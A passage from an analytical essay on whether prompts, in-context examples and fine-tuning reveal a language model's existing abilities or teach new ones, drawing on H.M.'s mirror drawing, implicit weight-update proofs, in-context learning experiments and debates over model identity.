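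The psychologist Brenda Milner asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while he could see the star and his hand only in a mirror. This is awkward for anyone at first. H.M. improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. He still had the skill after a break of nearly a year. His practice had left a trace that he could not report, so only a retest could reveal it.

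Stanley and Krakauer dispute the view, held by many scientists and philosophers, that H.M.'s case shows that a motor skill does not depend on knowing facts. They point out that somebody told H.M. what to do each time before he did the task, which the usual story leaves out. They also cite a 2010 study in which Roy and Park gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose purpose the patients could not guess. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only because the experimenters explained the tools again every day.

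On this account, practice made H.M.'s movements more precise, and that improvement lasted, while the instructions gave him information that he used and then forgot. Stanley and Krakauer conclude that H.M. never acquired a motor skill in the full sense, because a skilled person doesn't need to be told every day what the activity is. That seems a little strict, as most people would say that he got better at mirror drawing. But one can accept their point about the instructions without settling what "skill" means.

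Milner's instructions are the part of the case that resembles a prompt. H.M. needed them to begin, and needed them again the next day. They told him what to do with the star, rather than revealing something he already knew. If she had handed him a sheet with the rules of a new card game, he could presumably have played for as long as the sheet was in front of him.

H.M. forgot the facts but kept the improvement in his movements from practice. A frozen model keeps neither, because its weights are the same after a thousand rounds of the card game as before the first. Only a record in the context could improve its next round.

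### A weight change that nobody makes

A more technical objection is that help in the context does change the weights, in a sense. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a context has mathematically the same effect on a transformer block as a particular change to the block's weights.

Dherin and colleagues call the token that the model is currently processing the query. Without a context, the attention layer produces a vector **a** for the query. Adding a context shifts this vector by some amount **d**, so the MLP receives **a** + **d**. The MLP first multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, which gives W**a** without the context and W**a** + W**d** with it.

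Now suppose that we remove the context but want the same result. The MLP receives only **a**, so we have to change W to make up the difference. The required change is

ΔW = W**d****a**ᵀ / |**a**|²

where **a**ᵀ is **a** written as a row and |**a**|² is its squared length. To check this, multiply ΔW by **a**. Since **a**ᵀ**a** equals |**a**|², the two cancel and leave W**d**, which is exactly what was missing. Everything after this step then proceeds as if the context were still there.

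The formula multiplies a column of numbers, W**d**, by a row, **a**ᵀ. The resulting matrix has *rank one*, the simplest kind of nonzero change to a matrix. It is also the smallest change that produces the same result at this step, measured by the sum of the squares of its entries.

For example, let W be the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leaves every vector unchanged. Let **a** = (1, 0) and **d** = (0, 1). With the context, the result is **a** + **d** = (1, 1). The formula gives a ΔW with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so W + ΔW has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying this matrix by **a** alone also gives (1, 1).

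The result holds well beyond this simple case, although full-sized blocks also need adjustments to other parameters. Dherin and colleagues checked it on a ten-layer transformer, where the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends it to any token and any block in the stack. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to current model designs and tests it on Google's Gemma 3. With altered weights and no context, the model produced almost exactly the same probabilities as the original did with the context.

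As the context grows token by token, the equivalent change to the weights grows too, and Dherin and colleagues show that its steps take the form of *gradient descent*, the procedure developers use to adjust weights in training. Any series of weight changes can be written in this form, as they note, so the form alone is little evidence of a resemblance to training. Their experiment provides better evidence, because in a small model that predicted the values of simple functions, the equivalent changes reduced the error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did.

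The stored weights stay the same throughout, and ΔW only describes what the context does. Dherin and colleagues call the change "implicit" because the computer never makes it. If the user clears the context, **d** becomes zero, and so does ΔW.

The equivalent change also differs from one query to the next. Suppose that for a second query **a** = (0, 1), and the same context shifts it by **d** = (1, 0). The result should again be (1, 1), but the matrix that worked for the first query leaves (0, 1) unchanged. The second query needs its own ΔW, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0).

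A single lasting edit to W generally cannot reproduce the shifts that a context causes. Adding both changes to W gives a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which works for both queries. But a third query with **a** = (1, 1), which the context shifts by (0, 1), should give (1, 2), and the combined matrix gives (2, 2). No other matrix works for all three queries, because the first two already fix all four of its entries. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore had to calculate a new set of weights for every token that Gemma wrote.

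For any single query, a user who supplies the context gets the same output as if a developer had made the right change to the weights. This result rules out defending the second premise by claiming that prompts and weight changes affect a model's output in fundamentally different ways, so that only a weight change could amount to teaching. The premise still stands because only the weight change remains for the next query.

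### Two questions instead of one

The no-trace argument treats two questions as if they were one. The first is whether the help left a trace. The second is where the information behind the success came from, the model or the help. Each answer to one can go with either answer to the other:

| | No trace | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Information already in the model | A clearer wording leads the model to use a method it learned in training. | Fine-tuning leads the model to use that method whatever the wording. |
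| Information supplied by the help | The rules of an invented game are in the context until the user clears it. | The program saves the rules and adds them to every new context, or a developer trains them into the weights. |

People seldom need to separate these questions, because they can't switch off their memories. A girl who hears a new rule and uses it will normally remember at least part of it. If she still uses it next week, she must have stored it. If her improvement disappears when her teacher stops prompting her, the teacher may reasonably suspect that the prompts only directed her attention. A lasting change is therefore fairly good, though not perfect, evidence that a person has gained something new. The effect of a reminder can last too, and a tourist can read a sentence aloud from a phrasebook and forget it at once.

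Clearing a frozen model's context removes the improvement whether the prompt contained new rules or only clearer wording, so a retest cannot distinguish the two. The drop to 0.9% on CL-bench does not by itself show that the contexts supplied new information, since a model may also fail when a tester removes a useful reminder. Dou and colleagues could draw the stronger conclusion because they knew that specialists had invented or altered much of the material. Tolman and Honzik had the same advantage with their rats.

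The information can also come partly from the prompt and partly from the model. For example, a prompt may supply one missing step of a method that the model otherwise knows. Worked examples are especially hard to classify, because they may convey a method or only show which familiar task the user wants done.

### Systems that restore a trace

A model that starts afresh in every conversation is inconvenient, so developers have found several ways to make help last. The simplest is to save text in a file and put it back into the context later. The weights stay frozen, and the lasting change is in the file, which counts as part of the learner if the tester is testing the finished product.

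Most of the systems that Li and colleagues tested work like this. They include two commercial coding agents, programs that let a model run commands and edit files over many steps. Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code had a learning gain of 27.1 points on the invented games, and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex gained 22.2. The students with the highest peak scores gained 21.6 on average. A model with frozen weights can evidently improve as much as a person does over five or ten rounds, provided that the program carries a record forward. The hidden rules came from the games, so these systems combine new information with a trace.

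The saved record can help even when the details of the game change. In a game about pleasing one's boss, Opus 5 worked out a rule from earlier bosses and applied it to new ones, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. The benefit also depends on what the program saves. Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points with the full record but only 1.8 with EvoTest, a method that rewrites the model's instructions after each round. With Opus 5, the full record had no such advantage, and two methods that save short written lessons did about as well. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which also measures improvement over a series of tasks, a system that simply keeps earlier material in the context ranks first.

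A trace can also preserve a mistake. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one combination failed, and EvoTest then added an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. The full record would have shown that this instruction was based on a single failure.

*From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a system that writes a more selective kind of note. It processes an unfamiliar document and writes a short file of skills for working with it, which the program places before later prompts. The model still receives the document with each task. This too is new information with a trace, since the file is a trace and much of its content depends on the document.

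Developers can also move help from the context into the weights. In *context distillation*, they train the model to respond without a prompt the way it would with that prompt. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies this to lessons from experience. After playing a text game, a model writes down rules and strategies that should be useful on other boards, and training then transfers their effect to the weights. Dherin and colleagues tried a more direct method on a one-layer transformer. They calculated the implicit weight change for up to 100 queries and found the single fixed change that came closest to all of them. With enough queries, this "thought patch" also worked well on new ones, though only as an approximation.

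Distillation leaves a lasting change in the model without altering where the information came from, which shows clearly that the two questions are independent. If a developer distils the rules of the card game, the model gains new information that lasts. Distilling an instruction to check every answer may only make permanent the model's use of an ability it already had.

Some recent systems change the model's weights during use, so the second premise doesn't apply to them. TT-SI (Li and colleagues) finds cases where the model is uncertain, generates training examples from them and fine-tunes the model on the spot. To the extent that the examples come from the model itself, the information was already in the model, and the fine-tuning adds a change to the weights.

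A system from November 2026 belongs mostly in the same category. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a model with 27 billion weights that was given its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. Many of the failed answers had run out of tokens. The model identified an internal pattern that distinguished these from its finished answers, and edited its weights to weaken that pattern. It then scored 6.6 percentage points higher on 490 unseen problems. The grades came from outside the model and showed which answers had failed, but they contained no new mathematics.

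## Whether examples in a prompt identify a task or teach it

Researchers call a model's use of worked examples in a prompt *in-context learning*, although they disagree about whether it is learning at all. Suppose a prompt gives "dog → chien" and "house → maison" and ends with "tree →". A model trained on a lot of French needs the examples only to identify the task as translation into French. Now suppose the prompt gives "dog → velk", "dogs → velkan" and "house → orrim", in a newly invented language, and ends with "houses →". To answer "orriman", the model has to get both the noun and the plural ending from the examples.

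*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gave these two uses their usual names, *task recognition* and *task learning*. In task recognition, the examples show which of the tasks the model can already do is wanted. In task learning, they supply a mapping from inputs to answers that the model lacked. Neither changes a frozen model's weights, so the two differ only in where the information needed to succeed came from. Task recognition reveals an ability, while task learning gives the model something new that lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context.

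### Choosing among tasks the model knows

In 2022, Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference. On this account, the model behaves as if it had a list of tasks from its training, each with a starting probability, and used the examples to update those probabilities. The rule is

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(labels | inputs, task).

A task gains probability if it makes the labels in the prompt likely. The sign ∝ means the results still need to be rescaled to add up to 1.

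Suppose the inputs are short restaurant reviews, the labels are "yes" and "no", and there are three candidate tasks. The label might record whether the reviewer was pleased, whether the review mentions food, or whether it mentions the staff. Before any examples, these have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Suppose also that people who write examples get one label in ten wrong, so a label has a probability of 0.9 under a task that it fits and 0.1 under a task that it doesn't. The prompt then gives three examples:

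| | Pleased? | Mentions food? | Mentions staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any examples | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| "The soup was delicious" → yes | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| "The fish was burnt" → yes | 18% | 82% | 0.3% |
| "The waiter was charming" → no | 2% | 98% | 0.04% |

The first example fits two of the tasks equally well, so it does little except rule out the third. The second fits only the task about food. Multiplying that task's 33% by 0.9 and the 66% for the task about pleased reviewers by 0.1 puts food well ahead. If the prompt now ends with "The bread was stale", the probability of answering "yes" is 88%, compared with 34% before the examples. The examples made the model more likely to use its ability to notice food in a review, but they did not improve that ability.

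If the right task is missing from the list, no number of examples can lead the model to it. With these three candidates, it would never discover that "yes" meant an even number of words. A defender of the account can add that rule to the list, along with any other rule a critic thinks of. But if the list included every possible way of sorting reviews, the same calculation would be a general method of learning from data, which is how statisticians use it. Bayesian inference therefore amounts to recognition only if the list is fairly short and the model can already do the tasks on it.

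### Examples with the wrong labels

If examples only identify a task, it should not matter much whether their answers are correct. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, by replacing the correct labels in the examples with labels picked at random from the same set. A positive film review, for instance, might be labeled "negative". Accuracy on classification and multiple-choice questions typically fell by no more than five percentage points. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of an answer.

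The Bayesian account explains why a wrong label can still be useful. Suppose the labels in the restaurant prompt are "positive" and "negative" instead of "yes" and "no", and the first example labels the delicious soup "negative". If the task is about pleased reviewers, this label is a mistake, with a probability of 0.1. If the task is about food, the label is bizarre, with a probability of perhaps 0.001. The wrong label therefore raises the odds in favour of the first task from 2:1 to 200:1.

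In the experiment, the models did not need the correct pairings, but they might still have been able to learn from them. Most of the tasks were familiar, such as judging sentiment, so there was little to learn.

Pan and colleagues tested recognizing a task separately from learning it, using GPT-3 and two other families of models. In one condition they assigned the ordinary labels at random, so that the examples could support recognition but not learning. In another they kept the pairings correct but replaced the labels with abstract symbols, so that the model had to learn what each symbol stood for. With random labels, the models did better than chance, but neither larger models nor more examples improved the results. With abstract symbols, small models gained little from additional examples, while large ones kept improving. Pan and colleagues concluded that the ability to learn a task from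 examples appears as models get larger.

Even with abstract symbols as labels, a model may still be partly recognizing the task. It might recognize that the examples are about sentiment, a concept it already has, and learn only that A means "happy" and B means "sad". That mapping is new information, but much less than the model would need to learn what sentiment is.

The symbols also put the model at a disadvantage from the start, as Marinescu, Cho and Oermann (2025), in *On the relationship between the choice of representation and in-context learning*, point out. They write the model's probability for a label as proportional to the product of two factors,

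P(label | input, examples) ∝ q(label | input, examples) × p(label | input),

where p is how well the label suits the input before the model has seen any examples, and q is what the examples contribute. Take a choice between two labels, and suppose the examples multiply the odds of the correct one by three. If that label is "happy" and starts with a probability of 70%, it rises to about 88%. If it is "cloudy" and starts at 20%, it rises to only 43%, and the model still gets the answer wrong. The examples contributed the same amount each time, but a tester who counted correct answers would see learning only in the first case.

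To test the idea, Marinescu and colleagues needed labels ranging from apt to absurd. They wrote a program that searches the model's vocabulary for one-word labels that suit a small set of sentences, and they varied the number of sentences. With ten sentences and the largest model, the program returned "biomedical", "malware" and "cloudy" as names for three emotions. With forty it returned "panic", "rage" and "Cheers", and with seventy "fear", "angry" and "happy". The researchers then gave three Llama models, with one, eight and seventy billion weights, up to forty examples, and sometimes more, using each set of labels.

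Without examples, accuracy on the three-way task ranged from 33%, which is chance, to 87%. With examples, it generally rose, even in the smallest model, but the label sets ranked in roughly the same order. Accuracy rose most with middling labels, typically by 15 to 25 points. With the best labels it had little room to improve, and rose only from 84% to 87% in the largest model.

These results make a low score with abstract labels weaker evidence that a model cannot learn. But the two factors are less independent than Marinescu and colleagues' hypothesis suggests. With the worst labels, accuracy often barely changed however many examples the prompt contained, and the largest model made better use of each example than the others did. A label like "cloudy" may hide the fact that the sentences are about emotions, and the model would then have to recognise the task before it could learn the labels.

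### A formal definition of learning

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, approaches the question through learning theory, the branch of computer science that defines what it is to learn from examples. His definition adapts one that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. A learner f sees a set of labelled examples drawn from a distribution P, and must then label a new set E drawn from a distribution Q. It has learned the task if

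Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

whatever P and Q are. Here error(f, E) is the share of E that the learner labels wrongly, and ε and δ are small tolerances. In words, the learner must very probably make few mistakes, even on inputs of a different kind from those it saw.

The definition does not specify how the learner stores what it takes from the examples, so the learner could adjust its weights or, like a frozen model, keep the examples in its context. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning counts mathematically as learning, and that only experiments can show how well it works.

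This definition counters the view that nothing can learn without changing its weights. But it doesn't separate task learning from task recognition, because it depends only on mistakes made after the examples. A model that could already do the task, and needed the examples only to identify it, would satisfy the definition.

De Wynter's experiments come closer to separating the two, because he used artificial tasks on which a model's general knowledge is little help. They included deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of zeros, finding the pattern "abcabb" in a string, checking a path through a maze, and working out the money left after several vending machine purchases. He tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on nine such tasks, with up to 100 examples in the prompt, and collected 1.89 million predictions from each model. In some prompts he replaced the instructions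 with random words. He also mislabelled 5% of the items, so that a model that had learned a task could score no more than 95%.

With enough examples, the nonsense instructions worked nearly as well as the real ones. Since random words can't identify a task, the models must have been relying on the examples. Average accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 examples, far more than the three that were enough in the restaurant prompt. This gradual rise is what one would expect if a model were extracting a mapping from data rather than picking from a short list. But part of the rise came from models learning how to format their answers. With two examples and no instructions, they often gave answers in an unusable format, which de Wynter counted as wrong.

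The artificial tasks can't rule out recognition entirely either, because counting zeros and checking mazes are standard computer science exercises that the models may have seen in training. De Wynter accepts that this might explain the high scores at finding the pattern. But the models also did well at counting zeros and at checking whether a path visits every point of a network exactly once. He takes this as a sign that they can imitate a very simple kind of machine, rather than that they had seen the tasks before. Their results were uneven, though, and averaged over the four models, the best method scored 94% at finding the pattern but 63% at checking mazes, although the same kind of machine can do both. On the vending machine sums, the best average was 16%, and more examples hardly helped.

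The models' performance also declined when the test strings came from a different distribution than the examples. The decline was steepest for *chain-of-thought* prompts, in which the model writes out steps before answering, and was more than three times as steep as with examples alone. De Wynter infers that the models pick up regularities in the particular examples in the prompt, and that in-context learning is real but not robust.

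However, failing on unfamiliar inputs is poor evidence that no learning took place. De Wynter trained some conventional programs on the same data, including decision trees, which undoubtedly learn, and they too got worse on shifted inputs in every task except counting zeros. Valiant's original definition sets an easier standard, because it requires a learner to do well only on the distribution its examples came from. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. He expects them to do better but to have the same kinds of weakness.

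### A language from one book

Recognition cannot be the whole explanation if the material was not in the model's training data. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave models text from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters it shared with a correct translation. The models' best scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

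The models must have learned their Kalamang vocabulary from the prompt, so this is a clear case of task learning. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they also learned the grammar from the book's explanations, by separating those explanations from the translated example sentences. Nearly all of the improvement came from the sentences. The results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which the models had seen a little of in training. Information about grammar was more useful for tasks about grammar, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed.

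The invented language from the start of this section suggests why sentences could help so much without explanations. The pairs "dog → velk" and "dogs → velkan" already contain the plural ending, so a paragraph about plurals in "-an" would add little for a reader who can spot the pattern. The models already had that skill, along with English and a general grasp of what translation is. The sentences supplied the words and patterns of Kalamang. A single translation therefore draws on both recognising a familiar task and learning its unfamiliar content.

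The finding also shows that a tester can correctly conclude that a prompt supplied new information but misidentify which part supplied it. Aycock and colleagues had to test parts of the book separately to identify the source.

### Having the material and using it

Unlike Kalamang translation, CL-bench tests many kinds of new material. A later version, *CL-bench Life* (2026), uses everyday material such as months of bank statements. Success again depended on the supplied text, with GPT-5.4 solving 19.3% of the tasks when it had the text and 1.7% when it did not.

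Low scores are harder to explain when the model has everything it needs. Dou and colleagues classified the mistakes on CL-bench and found that GPT-5.1 had overlooked relevant material in 55% of its failures and misapplied it in 62% (many failures involved both). The ten models did worst when they had to discover a law from data rather than apply a rule stated in the context. They solved about 12% of the discovery tasks on average.

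Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, looked more closely at GPT-5.1's failures and found that many were near misses. The model met 76% of the individual requirements but met all the requirements in only 22.55% of tasks. Of the 281 tasks that it failed by a single requirement, about three quarters involved a local rule about what a valid answer must include or how it must look. For instance, a manual might say that the log must contain a particular warning whenever an event number is missing. A model could notice the missing number and still leave out the warning.

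Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods for retrieving material from the context or checking answers, and none beat the plain prompt by more than a point. They then asked the model to list the context's requirements, use the list to write an answer, and check and repair the answer. The score rose to 28.14%, which they describe as the best on the benchmark at the time. Lists from other tasks made the model do worse than no list, so the extra work alone did not produce the gain.

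When asked to list the rules in the context, GPT-5.1 covered 94.4% of the relevant requirements on the graders' checklists, which it was not given. But it often failed to apply those rules when asked only for an answer. The context supplied the rules, and the added steps revealed an ability to use them, so a single success on CL-bench may need both kinds of help.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found a similar gap by looking inside the models. They arranged 16 or 25 unrelated words along a line or in a square grid, without showing the model the arrangement. For a grid, the prompt contained a long random walk, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. As the walk went on, the model's vectors for neighbouring words became more alike, until the distances between vectors roughly matched the distances on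 the grid.

The prompt then gave about ten examples of a rule, such as answering with the word two places below, and asked the model to apply it to a new word. Four open models from Google's Gemma 3 family and the OLMo 2 family mostly did badly, answering correctly about 40% of the time on the smaller grid. When Lepori and colleagues instead stated every word's coordinates in the prompt, some of the models passed 75%. These models could follow the rule, and their vectors contained the map, but they could not reliably apply the rule to that map, which Lepori and colleagues call "inert".

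A long enough walk in the prompt already determines which words are neighbours, so stating the coordinates adds almost no new facts. It puts the existing ones in a form the model can use. This resembles revealing an ability, except that the information revealed came from the context rather than from training.

Lepori and colleagues also tested the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. These did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids, though the two Gemini models were almost perfect once they had the coordinates. Newer models seem to make better use of experience in the context. Epoch AI, a research group, has models play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* ten times in a row, with eight games for learning and two that count. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to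 improve substantially over the ten games. The game is a commercial product that models may have read about, so some of the improvement may come from using what they already knew.

### What the middle zone contains

The experiments so far compare average scores, but some questions may need no examples while others need new information. Cui and Sachan sort individual questions into those the model solves alone, those it solves only with examples, and those it doesn't solve. The second group might seem to list the model's latent abilities.

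Cui and Sachan treat their middle zone as a lower bound on the true middle zone, and their unsolved zone as an upper bound on the true unsolved zone, because their search may have missed better examples. This is correct if the true middle zone contains every question that some set of examples would lead the model to answer correctly. But their middle zone may not be a lower bound on what the model *can do*, because the search used the correct answers, and even gathered candidate examples partly by their similarity to the correct answer. For example, judging a text's stance has only three possible answers. If the correct one is "against", the search may fill the prompt with examples labelled "against". A model that just repeated the most common label would then get the question right, and the question would go into the middle zone. This is a less obvious version of the problem with the instruction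 to output 57.

One of Cui and Sachan's results fits this suspicion. On the stance task, examples tended to help most on the questions that a model was least able to answer without them. A prompt that pushes the model towards the right label would have that effect, since it helps most where the model was leaning towards the wrong one. Cui and Sachan prefer the explanation that some missing knowledge is easy to pick up from context, and they cite earlier work in which models learned to use labels with swapped meanings. Both explanations could be partly right.

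A model is less able to solve a school mathematics problem by repeating a label from the examples, because the answer is a worked solution ending in a number. But an example whose solution resembles the correct one may supply the method. If the girl's teacher showed her a solved problem about a discounted bicycle, she might find the price of the coat by changing the numbers. She would have learned something from the example only if she didn't already know the method.

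Cui and Sachan mention that the LLaMA models' developers may have trained them on problems from the same collection. If so, examples from it would bring out abilities the models already had more than teach them new ones. Much of the middle zone in mathematics therefore probably consists of revealed abilities, though this doesn't settle the matter for any particular question.

The zones also differ from model to model. For each pair of models, Cui and Sachan calculated how much of the smaller zone lay inside the larger. In mathematics, this overlap averaged 84% for questions solved alone but only 58% for the middle zone, where it was as low as 21% for one pair. Whether a question is in the middle zone therefore depends on what the particular model knows and which examples suit it, as well as on how hard the question is.

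A tester could learn more about what the middle zone contains by changing the examples:

- If the model still succeeds when their answers are wrong or random, they were probably identifying the task.
- If it adopts a wrong method that they demonstrate, its success probably depended on the method they supplied.
- If a fixed set of examples, chosen without looking at the answers, also helps on new questions, a leaked answer is an unlikely explanation.

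None of these tests is decisive. A model that knows the right method may still follow a wrong one because it takes the examples as instructions. Cui and Sachan didn't run such tests, so their middle zone probably mixes revealed abilities, temporary ones, and some answers that the examples gave away.

Cui and Sachan also compared the zones with results from fine-tuning. They trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems for five passes over the data and recorded its *loss* on each problem, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Average loss was highest for problems in the unsolved zone, lower for the middle zone and lowest for problems the model could solve alone. Cui and Sachan infer that what is hard to learn from examples in a prompt is also hard to learn by fine-tuning. They used this to order the training data, starting with the problems for which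 they predicted that examples would help most. In most cases, the model improved faster and ended up better than one trained on the same problems in random order.

The finding might mean that prompts and fine-tuning draw on the same partial knowledge, but the comparison of losses covers only one model and one set of problems. A link was also likely from the start, because the search had picked examples that made the correct answer more probable, and the loss measures how improbable that answer is. If a problem's answer stayed improbable even with the best available examples, the problem could be expected to have a high loss in training too. The order of difficulty would be much the same whether fine-tuning strengthened a method the model half knew or taught it a new one.

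## Fine-tuning makes a second model

A developer fine-tunes a model on 200 coat problems, and it then solves new ones of a kind it used to get wrong. The training may have revealed an ability the model already had or built a new one. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the weights, so what the success shows about the original weights depends on whether the models before and after training count as one model or two.

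### One model or two

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its design and weights, and they count a fine-tuned model as a second model. They argue that a developer can train a new model starting from an old model's weights instead of random ones, and that fine-tuning differs from this only in degree. If long training from old weights produces a new model, there seems to be no principled point at which shorter training would fail to produce one.

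Harding and Sharadin concede that if a developer can fine-tune a model to do a task with "very little compute" compared with its original training, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They also suggest light fine-tuning as a practical alternative to searching for the best prompt, and the amount of fine-tuning needed as a measure of how hard the ability is to bring out.

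On a rival view, a model is a *lineage*, a series of sets of weights, each derived from the one before. It persists through training as a person persists through school. People who work with models often talk this way. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then abruptly switched them to another, to imitate children adopted from abroad. The models lost the first language but relearned it 14% faster than models that had never been exposed to it learned it. Strictly, a model can only *re*learn a language if the same model learned it before. Harding and Sharadin themselves talk this way when they write that a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests "retains" the underlying ability.

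On either view, a claim about the earlier weights needs its own evidence. The lineage view can obscure this by treating the tuned model and the original as one model. Even if they are one model, its ability to solve coat problems after tuning doesn't show that it could solve them before. David Lewis would have remained the same person if he had learned Finnish, but that would not have shown that he spoke it as a baby.

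### From the tuned model back to the original

Harding and Sharadin's concession can be spelled out as an argument:

1. After very little fine-tuning, a model succeeds at a task that the original failed.
2. So little fine-tuning can't have supplied most of what the task requires.
3. So the original's weights already held most of it.
4. If a model's weights hold most of what a task requires, the model has the ability, even if it has never shown it.
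5. So the original had the ability.

The second premise depends on the words "very little". Harding and Sharadin measure fine-tuning against the original training, but that training covered an enormous range of subjects, and a tiny fraction of it may be enough to teach one more. For a model trained on 550 billion tokens, 0.05% is 275 million tokens, or more than two thousand books. Similarly, someone who learns a card game in five minutes after fifteen years at school has had very little extra teaching, but she didn't know the game beforehand.

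The fourth premise is disputable too. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or *steering* (altering the model's activations while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. By this definition, if no prompt or steering can bring out an ability in the original model, the model lacks it, even if very brief training would produce it. Harding and Sharadin can avoid the dispute by treating quick success after fine-tuning as a sign that a suitable prompt exists but nobody has found it. That is a reasonable guess about the original model, but it could be wrong.

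### Four changes to a model

Harding and Sharadin's view implies that a developer who slightly changes one weight out of seven billion has made a new model. This sounds pedantic, and the lineage view fits ordinary speech better, but a change to one weight can matter a great deal. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, describe a toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, that turns an input *x* into *abx*. The input is always 1 or −1, and the task is to return it unchanged. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the output is always 0. One step of gradient descent changes *a* to 1, and the model then returns every input correctly.

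This fine-tuning was minimal, a single step that changed one weight, but one step of training on the opposite task, returning −*x*, would have set *a* to −1 and made the model perfect at that task instead. The original model could do neither task and was equally easy to train on either. Quick success after fine-tuning is therefore better evidence of an existing ability if the same amount of training would not have produced a rival ability.

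If *a* and *b* are both 0, the output is again always 0, but gradient descent never changes either weight, because changing one alone has no effect while the other is 0. The two untrained toy models therefore compute the same function, but one learns the task in a single step and the other never learns it. This is a problem for Harding and Sharadin, who treat identifying a model by its weights as the same thing as identifying it by the function it computes.

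An *adapter* is a small set of additional weights that a developer trains while leaving the original ones frozen. She can keep it in a separate file and attach or detach it at will. This is a problem for the lineage view, which implies that the model learns an ability whenever she attaches the file and forgets it whenever she detaches it, even though neither step involves training. It is simpler to say that the original model plus the adapter can do something that the original alone can't. Like a prompt, an adapter might nudge the model toward a method it already has or supply the whole method, so being removable doesn't show where the information came from. An adapter can also suppress an ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used adapters to scramble a model's processing of a sensitive area of biology. Anyone who could detach such an adapter would recover the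 original model with its knowledge intact.

Fine-tuning is most like school when the training is long and the material is new. Willison (2026) reports that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on English text from before 1931. Fine-tuning it on 100,000 records of software engineering work produced *talkie-1930-coder*, which fixes about 4.5% of the 446 software problems in a standard test. That score is low, but books from before 1931 contain no Python, so the model must have acquired the language through fine-tuning, and it is natural to say that talkie learned to program.

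The original model already had some of the ability the task needs. *Introducing talkie* describes a test in which models trained on old text were given a few Python functions in the context and 100 attempts at each problem. In one success, the context included a function that shifts letters along the alphabet, and the model wrote the function that shifts them back, mainly by changing a plus to a minus. It could follow a pattern and reverse it, which is a small part of programming.

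Finally, a developer might start from the old weights and then train for as long as the original training took. The lineage view still counts the result as the same model, although the old weights may no longer affect what it does. Harding and Sharadin's view seems better here. A developer can measure how much the old weights contributed by repeating the same training from random ones. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) includes this comparison for a method that trains a model to keep its abilities in one field and lose the rest. Training from random weights produced scores of nearly 0%, so the tuned model's success depended heavily on the original weights.

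Plantinga and colleagues got the opposite result for their models' second language. A model trained on German and then French predicted French with 93.6% accuracy, and a model trained only on French for the same total time reached 93.7%. The first model's success in French is therefore almost no evidence of what the German model could do. But the German training did have a lasting effect, mostly in the lowest layers, which process raw sound. When they replaced the lowest layers with those of a model that had not switched languages, much of the advantage in relearning disappeared.

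Neither view fits all four cases, but each has a use. Someone testing an ability should attribute it to a particular set of weights, because those weights explain the answers. The lineage describes how the weights came about. Developers already track both. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists the original model and its tuned descendant separately, and calls the descendant a "version" of the original.

### The original is still there

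The girl's teacher can't go back and test whether she could have solved the coat problem yesterday, but the developer can open yesterday's file and give the unaltered model the same problem today. If it still fails, one model can solve the problem and the other can't, so "the model can do it" is ambiguous until the developer says which model she means. She could also fine-tune the same original twice, once on French and once on chess, and get two different models from it.

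The developer can also still investigate the question about the original by trying new prompts on it, or by training fresh copies on different material and comparing them. Someone who touches Martin's dead wire and finds it live may have made it live, but the developer still has an untouched copy of the model to test. The answer matters in practice because a company that publishes a model's weights has to worry about what strangers could bring out of them.

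### Recovering facts that the retraining left out

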